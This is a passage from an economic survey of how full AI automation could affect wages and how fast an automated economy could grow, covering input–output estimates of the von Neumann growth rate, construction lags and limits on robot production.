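| Elasticity between machines and people | No land limit | Land receives 5% of income | Land receives 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
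| 2 | +41% | +39% | +22% |
| 10 | +7% | +4% | −18% |
| 50 | +1% | −2% | −24% |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | −4% | −26% |

Progress that makes people and machines equally more productive would stop the decline, but with fixed land and perfect substitution, wages would eventually level off instead of rising.

Nobody can measure this elasticity for machines that don't yet exist. If the machines could do every job as well as people, the elasticity would stay finite only for jobs where customers care whether a person does the work. Korinek suggests that these could include childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. People still spend money on horses and sailing boats even though engines have replaced them, so old-fashioned services can keep a market, but nobody can predict its size from theory.

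### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the years before full automation. Production again consists of many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. One unit of capital can do the work of one person at any automated task. At the start, the economy has 4.6 units of capital per worker, machines do 61 per cent of tasks, and workers receive 66 per cent of income.

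Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than there are workers for each human task. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. Beyond that point, too few human tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people have to work alongside machines at tasks that both can do, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. More investment raises this threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

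Korinek and Suh ran four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise with it indefinitely.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
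- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

With these parameters, a collapse leaves wages about 64 per cent below their starting level. The fourth scenario shows that a collapse need not be permanent.

In the model, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the past rate was about 1.7 per cent, so automation could speed up a great deal before wages stopped growing. But the margin is this large only because Korinek and Suh assume that capital produces half its own value every year. If capital were less productive, a slower rate of automation would be enough to outpace investment.

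It also disappears when they add a fixed natural input that receives 10 per cent of income. Even in the slow first scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The stock of machines stops growing once each machine earns just enough to cover its wear and the return savers require. But technology in this simulation improves only through automation, so general technological progress could postpone the decline.

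Wages also rise and then fall in the baseline simulation of a model described in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026). In that model, machines first take over mental work and push people into physical work. However, automation can raise output enough to prevent the fall in wages.

### Would workers as a group lose?

Restrepo (2025) reaches a more favourable result in *We Won’t be Missed*, which considers an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough processing power. Computing power grows without limit, and machines take over every task essential to growth. A worker's wage cannot then exceed the value of the computing needed to replace them. People may still do inessential work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but for less than the computing would cost.

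Output keeps growing while wages stay below this ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers might ultimately perform 10^54 operations per second. All human brains together perform at most about 10^28.

Yet Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before the machines existed. Workers could always move as a group to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, labour goes where it is worth most, so the group's wages outside the zone must at least equal what it could produce inside.

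The proof holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real AI-free zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo accepts this but expects any loss to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and land rents combined would still rise.

Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Thompson and colleagues consider a gain over today's partly automated economy much less certain. Today's workers already benefit from machines, and the American example shows how they could lose that benefit when the return on capital rises.

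Wages may not move smoothly toward the end point. If computing power limits automation, each group's wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. If machines' abilities are the limit, firms can automate a task as soon as a new method works, and wages can drop suddenly. Workers with skills that machines still lack may earn a large premium until machines can do all of those workers' tasks.

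### Falling wages and falling incomes

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income shrinks. If output per worker rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 12 per cent, wages double. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share contributed 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. The estimate is fragile because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse the result.

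Lower wages need not mean lower incomes, since people can also own machines and land. Hanson notes that if people keep a constant fraction of all capital, their incomes can rise as fast as output even while wages collapse. This holds whether machines are property or keep their own earnings and repay the investors who financed them.

Keeping a constant fraction requires saving, however. Suppose someone who earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments loses the wages. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year and reinvests half its output, they would have to reinvest half of the $5,000 and live on $2,500 at first. That $2,500 would double every 3.5 years and pass the original $55,000 after about 15 and a half years, but a person with no investments would have nothing to reinvest.

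For many people, then, the outcome would depend on redistribution. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that full automation could even reduce inequality, because taxing robot owners would not discourage anyone from working. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power. Pay might then no longer match what workers add to output, and people might need transfers to maintain their welfare. Countries rich in minerals are a partial precedent. Autor and Kausik observe that labour's share of income in these countries is typically low, wealth is very unequal and the democratic record is poor. They add that Norway, however, has remained a democracy and invests its oil revenue in a fund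 that plausibly benefits most citizens.

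## The fastest rate at which an industrial economy can reproduce itself

The growth models so far have taken A, the number of machines one machine can build in a year, as given. Whether an automated economy doubles in one year or in twenty depends mainly on this number. Nobody can observe A directly, but several researchers have estimated it from the detailed figures governments collect on what existing factories, mines and power plants use and produce.

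### Two rough estimates

In an appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots could double at first. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI systems that control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

They begin by comparing what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, manufacturing could have duplicated its capital in about two years. (With compounding it would take about 17 months, since the new factories would start producing before the two years were up.)

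This figure needs correcting in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making physical capital is human labour, which robots would have to replace. But automated factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think would outweigh the cost of the robots. They also expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, and estimate a doubling time of a year or less. Most of the reduction from two years to one comes from the expected productivity gain from AI management, which nobody has measured.

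Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never stops works three times as many hours and, if AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves, does twice as much per hour. Its work is worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too short, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Firms might spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of robot factories must double too, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years. AI could then remove the cost of human planning and engineering, perhaps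 half the cost of a robot, which brings the estimate back to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the comparison of output with capital.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation, in which a $100,000 robot returns 200 per cent a year and pays for itself in under six months. It adds that robots could multiply faster than this at first, because such returns would attract money from the rest of the economy. The payback time also depends on today's wages, which competition from robots would lower. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how keen investors would be than of how fast machines can copy themselves.

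Both methods cover only part of the supply chain. The $5.4 trillion leaves out the value of the mines, power plants and roads that manufacturing depends on, and many manufacturers make food or medicines instead of machines. A better estimate has to include everything that goes into making machines and nothing else.

### Von Neumann's growth model

In the 1930s John von Neumann, who later designed the self-copying constructor, worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. In his model, each production method turns some goods into others in fixed proportions, and producers can use it on any scale. People consume only what they need to work, and all other output goes back into production. Land and labour are available without limit. Unlimited labour was an unrealistic assumption for an economy of people, but it suits an economy that builds its own workers.

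A self-reproducing economy can grow steadily only as fast as its scarcest good allows. Von Neumann proved that some mix of activities makes this rate as high as possible, and that at this maximum the interest rate equals the growth rate. Economists now call the maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. Making one machine a year ties up 1 machine and uses 1 unit of steel, and making that steel ties up another 0.5 of a machine. Producing one machine a year therefore takes 1.5 machines, so the economy grows at 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about twelve and a half months. Counting only the machine used in the machine factory would give a growth rate of 1.0. If 10 per cent of machines wear out each year, growth falls to 0.57. If steel needs twice as much capital, producing one machine a year ties up 2 machines, and growth is 0.5 before depreciation.

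The rate of 0.67 also requires two-thirds of the machines to make machines and one-third to make steel. If the split is half and half, growth falls to 0.5 and half the steel goes to waste. If nine-tenths of the machines make machines, a steel shortage limits growth to 0.2.

Real supply chains also contain loops. If steel mills use 0.2 units of steel for every unit they make, they have to produce 1.25 units to deliver one. This requires 0.625 machines instead of 0.5 and lowers growth before depreciation from 0.67 to 0.62.

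### Input–output tables

Applying this to a real economy requires knowing what every industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief began compiling this information in the 1930s, in what he called input–output tables. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The tables show, for instance, how much aluminium aircraft makers buy and how much electricity aluminium smelters buy. The US Census Bureau runs the survey every five years. The tables take years to assemble, and the most recent detailed set describes 2017. Other official tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

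In an economy that reinvests everything, each good has three uses:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

Here g is the growth rate, and "capital in use" is the total stock of that good installed in all industries. Each good has one such equation, and the unknowns are g and the relative sizes of the industries. A theorem about tables of positive numbers guarantees that exactly one solution has positive output in every industry. The von Neumann rate is the value of g in that solution.

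In 1945, Leontief used input–output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points, and military planners took up the method to study how fast industry could mobilise. This is encouraging, but the projection concerned materials used up in production over five years of ordinary growth. It didn't test the capital figures, on which the von Neumann rate mainly depends.

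### The maximum rate for the United States

Binder calculated the von Neumann rate for a fully automated American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that began in spring 2026. The main calculation uses the 2017 tables for 398 sectors and assumes that technology stays as it was, except that machines do all the work. It covers $34 trillion of capital, including about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms rely on.

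If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double every 1.1 years. With the same factories, the US economy now takes decades to double because labour limits it. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

The rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the equipment runs. Binder used Census surveys of manufacturers, supplemented by other figures for mining, utilities and construction, to define four levels:

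- Current use is what plants actually do.
- Full production means no idle machines during existing shifts.
- Emergency use means working around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance.
- Continuous use means running all 168 hours of every week, which is a theoretical maximum.

Binder then added the costs of replacing labour, getting fuel and minerals from poorer sources or replacing fossil fuels, and waiting for construction. The figures below come from the 9 May 2026 revision, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

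| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | Continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with everything included | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

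Binder expects equipment use in an automated economy to fall between the emergency and continuous levels. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. At the continuous level, cranes and diggers would have to do about four times as much work as they do now, because construction runs 40 hours a week in the data.

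Harder use may also wear machines out faster. The main figures assume that a machine loses the same value each year however much it runs. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower at continuous use.

All the rates in the table assume that owners reinvest everything. Consumption would lower them, by about half in Binder's example.

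### Replacing workers with robots and computers

Replacing labour has a small effect because Binder expects the replacements to be cheap. A mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time employees. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it earns back its price in six weeks.

The AI that controls the robot, or replaces an office worker, runs in a data centre. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. According to an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, the server can do about 30 times as many calculations per second as a human brain needs. It also runs all year, whereas an employee works about 2,000 hours, so it replaces roughly 130 people. The computing needed to replace one worker therefore costs about $3,300.

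Binder tested these assumptions by making the robot bodies ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing. Growth falls from 0.56 to 0.33 at current use, from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency use and from 1.26 to 0.69 at continuous use. These rates exclude mining costs and construction lags. At current use the economy would still double in 2.1 years. In a later article, Binder describes a tenfold rise in these costs as having no significant effect, but in the May figures it cuts growth by more than 40 per cent.

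Even the tenfold test covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, and its upper end is about 100 times the central estimate. At that upper end, the computing for one worker would cost over $300,000. Binder, posting as djbinder, accepted in a reply to a commenter that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth greatly, but he expected them to fall quickly.

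### What such an economy would make

An economy growing at the maximum rate would produce a very different mix of goods. The table shows the six largest sectors that *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists and the two new sectors that replace human workers.

| Sector | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
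| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six sectors grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. The exact shares mean little, since prices would change with the mix of output, but the direction is clear. Machinery's share rises 16-fold, while goods and services that only consumers want drop out of the calculation. As in Ray and Mookherjee's theory, growth doesn't require automating everything. Binder concludes that the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

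### Other countries

American industry might be unusual, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This version is coarser, with only 45 sectors, and gives 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61. The other results range from 0.39 in Germany, where output would double in 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, where it would double in one year. Japan's result is 0.50.

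Those figures leave out Britain and Ireland, whose rates of 0.92 and 1.14 reflect faulty data. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland from factories elsewhere, which makes Irish capital look much more productive than it is. The remaining 16 countries average 0.54, the same as the American figure. This is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to American production. But it doesn't rule out errors that affect every country's statistics, and the sample excludes China, the world's largest manufacturer.

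### How construction lags slow growth

New capital produces nothing while people or robots are still building it. In an economy with a single good, where each machine makes A machines a year and each takes τ years to enter service, the machines starting work today come from the output of τ years ago. The economy was then smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

g = A·e^(−gτ)

A lag slows growth but leaves it exponential. If A is 0.8, a lag of six months lowers the growth rate from 0.80 to 0.59, a lag of one year lowers it to 0.49, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.38.

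A construction lag reduces growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. With a one-year lag, doubling A from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75. Once the lag is longer than the doubling time, better machines add little to growth, and faster construction adds much more.

Binder gives buildings and equipment different lags. At emergency use, with robot and computing costs included but no delay for equipment, the economy grows at 0.79 if buildings appear at once, 0.68 if they take half a year, 0.60 if they take one year and 0.49 if they take two.

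The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually until the factory opens. The six-month lag in the main estimate therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Even with a two-year lag, which corresponds to four years of construction, the economy would double in about 17 months.

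The main estimate is more optimistic about equipment, which it assumes is working about five weeks after production. Some specialised machines now take more than a year to arrive. If this lag were six months, growth would fall from 0.66 to 0.58. Both figures include the six-month lag for buildings but exclude mining costs.

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives every sector its own lag, including the months a chip plant needs after construction before it works reliably, and counts the time materials spend in transport and processing. Growth at emergency use is 0.68, up from 0.63 with only two lags. But this version removes all permitting time and assumes the fastest construction speeds yet demonstrated. It also ignores waiting lists for equipment such as turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they reflect a shortage of factories rather than the time needed to make the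 equipment. That is reasonable for an economy that already has enough turbine factories, but today's economy does not.

### Fixed recipes

The calculation assumes that each industry keeps using the same mix of inputs as in 2017. This makes the estimate too low, because if labour became almost free, firms could keep their old methods and would switch only to better ones. Binder points out that American methods are suited to expensive workers, who need offices and driver's cabs, and to low interest rates, which favour machines that last for decades.

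Trammell and Korinek use a growth model in which the elasticity of substitution between equipment and workers is 1. At Binder's prices, a robot body and computing able to replace one worker cost about $11,000. With this cost and the same US capital and output figures as before, the model gives an A of about 2.5 a year, because firms would use many robots with very little equipment. With Binder's fixed recipes, even free labour allows growth of only 0.61 a year. The 2.5 figure is almost certainly too high, since a robot cannot make steel without a furnace, but flexible recipes could still speed up growth a great deal.

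*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the free-labour rate for the United States has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital for each unit of output.

Fixed recipes could still make the estimate too high for other reasons. They imply that robots can take over every job without costly changes to the plant, and that a thousand steel mills would each work as well as the first. The model also has no fixed factor, so poorer ores increase the need for mining equipment, but land never runs out.

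### Dollars in place of quantities

The tables record dollars, while self-replication depends on tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. However, a change in the price of a good does not affect the calculated growth rate if the price changes by the same proportion for every buyer. If steel became twice as expensive, each machine would contain twice as many dollars of steel, but making a dollar's worth of steel would tie up half as much equipment, so the two changes would cancel. The collapse of prices in an automated economy would therefore not invalidate the calculation.

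Errors arise when buyers pay different prices for the same thing, or when one heading covers different things. Imports also cause errors, because the model treats the United States as a closed economy. It counts chips that an American firm buys from Taiwan as if American factories had made them by American methods.

The way old machines are valued could be a larger problem. Official figures for capital subtract the value that machines have lost with age. A ten-year-old press may be worth half its original price but still stamp as many panels as a new one. In an economy that doubled every year, nearly all machines would be new, so producing the same output could take more capital than the tables show. In the two-good example, growth before depreciation would halve if producing the same output took twice as much capital. The true effect is probably smaller, since many old machines produce less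 than new ones, but it would still lower the maximum rate below Binder's figures.

The result is also a growth rate of physical output. Binder does not try to convert it into GDP, because machines and the goods they make would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor measure of their value.

### Averaged sectors and chip supply

Even a table with 398 sectors averages over the millions of products that an economy makes. Repeating the calculation with fewer sectors tests the effect of this averaging. With 71 sectors instead of 398, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a rate of 0.57 instead of 0.61 for free labour at current use, and 0.71 instead of 0.79 at emergency use with robot and computing costs. The coarser table gives a lower rate in both cases, which suggests that averaging makes the estimate too low.

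But the test is weaker than it seems, because the official figures on how much capital each industry needs cover only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors is given the average for the larger industry it belongs to. The detailed version therefore contains more information about which sectors use which materials, but hardly more about how much equipment each product requires. If a sector makes one product that needs little capital and another that needs a lot, and growth mostly requires the second, the average will be too low.

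Semiconductors are the most worrying case because every robot and data centre needs chips, and chip plants are expensive, slow to build and dependent on specialised machines that very few companies can make. Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that chips make up a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that long lead times would not matter much either, because the economy could invest more in chip production to compensate.

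That reply holds for an economy already growing at a steady rate. If growth is 0.59 a year and a chip plant takes three years to enter service, the economy will be almost six times as large when the plant opens as when construction began. Builders must therefore start nearly six plants for every one that opens today. This is a heavy burden for the chip industry, but the rest of the economy could support it. If chip plants would take 1 per cent of all investment without the delay, they would take roughly 6 per cent with it.

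However, an input can be important even if it makes up a small share of capital. Each of Feynman's Autofacs needed only a kilogram of outside parts, but those parts still limited how fast the Autofacs could multiply. Chips differ because the economy can make more of them, but only if the industries that supply chip plants can also double. The tables cannot show whether they can. Binder had not investigated chips in detail and acknowledged that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector.

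### From possible growth to likely growth

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of a podcast with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) objected more generally that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is correct about the von Neumann rate, a maximum that an economy reaches only if it is fully automated, has the right mix of industries and reinvests everything.

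Binder replies that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. The figures partly support this, since no plausible adjustment for construction lags or the cost of robots brings growth down to anywhere near today's 2 or 3 per cent a year. But growth could be slow if the premises about saving, government permission or natural inputs were false. The tables cover only natural inputs, and only in part.

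One way to judge the likelihood is to look for signs that production is becoming self-replicating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows a product's supply chain and adds up how much of its price goes to the owners of capital. Suppose a machine sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $40 in wages, spends $30 on steel and keeps $30. The steelmaker pays $10 of its $30 in wages and keeps $20. The owners of capital then receive $50 of the $100. If machines made the product and everything that went into it without human help, the owners would receive all $100.

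In July 2026 this share was flat or slightly falling in electronics, and the highest share in any sector was below its peak earlier in the century. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 indicators, although some, such as capital's share of total income, were unusually high. Like the supply-chain evidence that Trammell and Korinek mention, these figures would give little warning of a sudden change.

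## Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. It makes few machines and hardly any capable robots. Investors would first have to build up the industries that make machines, so the first doubling of output after full automation would take longer than later ones.

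### Growing from a seed

Binder estimates the delay with a simple model. Each year investors put a share i of today's GDP, Y, into a fully automated sector that starts with no capital. The sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital, K, grows at rate g, and the outside investment adds a further iY a year:

dK/dt = gK + iY

After t years the sector's capital is

K = (iY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

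If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y. That takes capital of cY, where c is the capital–output ratio, the value of machines and buildings needed for one unit of yearly output. Setting K equal to cY gives the time to the first doubling:

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·c/i)

The United States invests about 13 per cent of GDP in buildings and equipment. That share is a rough upper limit for i, because most other output would be useless to an automated factory. The table uses a capital–output ratio of 2.5, close to the American figure.

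| Share of GDP invested each year | First doubling if g = 0.3 | First doubling if g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 1% | 14.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.1% | 22.1 years | 12.2 years |

If the sector grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, cutting investment 130-fold only triples the time needed to double the economy. Each tenfold cut adds about 3.8 years, which is how long the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself. Investing even 0.1 per cent of GDP, or $29 billion a year, would double the economy in about 12 years. The growth rate matters much more than the level of investment, since halving it adds two years when investment is high and ten when it is low.

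Later doublings are faster because the automated sector makes up more of the economy. With 13 per cent invested and a growth rate of 0.6, the second doubling takes 1.7 years and the third takes 1.4. The doubling time approaches a steady 1.2 years.

The ratio of 2.5 is probably too high for the automated sector, since it includes housing and offices. A sector that adds 60 per cent to its capital every year must produce output worth at least 60 per cent of that capital, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.7. Using 1.7 shortens the first doubling from 4.2 to 3.6 years. But the formula also assumes that investors can turn any part of that 13 per cent into whatever the automated sector needs, and house builders cannot quickly start making machine tools.

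### Changing the mix of industries

To include such obstacles, Binder modelled the transition in 71 sectors of the American economy. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Each sector can produce only as much as its installed capital allows. Its output must supply other industries, replace worn-out capital and meet people's consumption before any is left for expansion. In the basic version, consumption of every good stays at today's level, so living standards do not change.

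The planner needs a goal, but the choice of goal makes little difference to the plan until near the end. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. A driver on a long journey usually saves time by going out of the way to reach a motorway and leaving it only near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should first build the mix of industries that grows fastest, let it grow for most of the period, and switch to shoes near the end. A planner who wants electricity should follow almost the same plan but switch to electricity instead.

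In the model, machinery and metals double within months, because their output is small and the rest of the economy can supply what they need to expand. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the key sectors. They are already a large part of the economy, so the other sectors have less spare output to devote to them, and power plants need a lot of capital per unit of output. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

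| Years for utilities to double, with no construction lags | First doubling | Second | Third | At maximum growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current equipment use | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computing, current use | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| With the cost of robots and computing, emergency use | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries. Running equipment around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years, far more than free labour does.

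Construction lags and lower saving both lengthen the transition. The next table shows the results for two saving rates under emergency use, with consumption kept at or above today's level.

| Share of GDP saved | Construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
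| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Saving more than about 70 per cent of GDP would not shorten it, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would cut the time by a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which is of little use for making factories, and people are using most of the rest.

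These times are probably somewhat optimistic. The planner never builds the wrong thing, whereas real investors would have to guess which industries would be short of capacity. The planner also has working robots and round-the-clock operation from the first day. At emergency use and 50 per cent saving, a six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling. If it added as much at current use, the first doubling would take about six years. But industry may shift towards robots and machinery before full automation arrives, which would shorten these times.

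Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

### How fast robot production could grow

Binder's American economy has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, offers a way to check the first number. It estimates how many robots the world makes now and which parts would run out first.

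| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to the future because growth started from only a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or publicity rather than for work. Robot arms, which do much of the work in factories, have the slowest growth in the table.

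Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid design in the study needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and about 2 million of the second each year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

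That limit is about 30 times the output of 2025, but if each robot replaced four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, 500,000 robots would do the work of only 2 million people, or 1.2 per cent of American workers. Robots with dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs like it could triple the number of reducers per robot.

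Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one.

Building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant would take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are small for the world economy, so labour would not be the main obstacle.

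Wartime production shows how much urgency can speed up industrial growth. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took the United States four years, even with huge government funding.

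Denain and Rivière combined these limits in a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

If production reached 7.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and doubled during 2031, the world would have about 17 million of them four years after the surge began. If production reached only 2 million a year before doubling, there would be about 5 million. Binder's 20 million is therefore at the optimistic end, especially as all of his robots are in the United States. His model cannot show a shortage of reducers, because they are part of a much larger machinery sector.

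Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Their estimates are most useful for the first few years, before there are enough capable robots to speed up production much.

### People directed by AI

Human workers could increase production while robots are still scarce. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe a first stage in which AI systems can do all office work but people still do most physical work. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them in real time. The same data would help it reorganise whole factories and coordinate large building projects.

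They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought suggests it could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies three gains:

- Workers become twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become three times as productive, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
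- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. But the first two gains may overlap, since the best firms probably employ many of the best workers. A top firm may also owe part of its lead to newer machines or a popular product, which its competitors could not all get by following an AI system's advice.

The estimate also leaves out equipment, which is a larger problem. If all three gains count as extra labour, the economy has 12 times as much effective labour working with the same machines. In the Solow model, where labour has an exponent of 2/3, output then rises 5.2-fold. If equipment and labour are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 and the same initial shares of income, output rises only 2.6-fold.

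Better organisation could also get more out of the machines, but running all equipment without a break would only slightly more than double the maximum growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. To triple their output, existing machines would also have to work faster or waste less. A two- to fivefold gain is easier to defend than a tenfold one, and even the smaller gain depends on people being willing to retrain and work under constant surveillance.

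A much smaller gain would still help to start the automated economy. Suppose AI direction raised output by half and all the extra output went into automated factories. Investment in those factories would rise from 13 to 63 per cent of the original GDP. With a growth rate of 0.6 per year and a capital–output ratio of 2.5, the automated sector would match today's economy in 2.0 years instead of 4.2. The extra output would have to consist of machinery, steel and buildings, but the industries that produce these are where additional manual workers would be most useful.

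### Has the transition begun?

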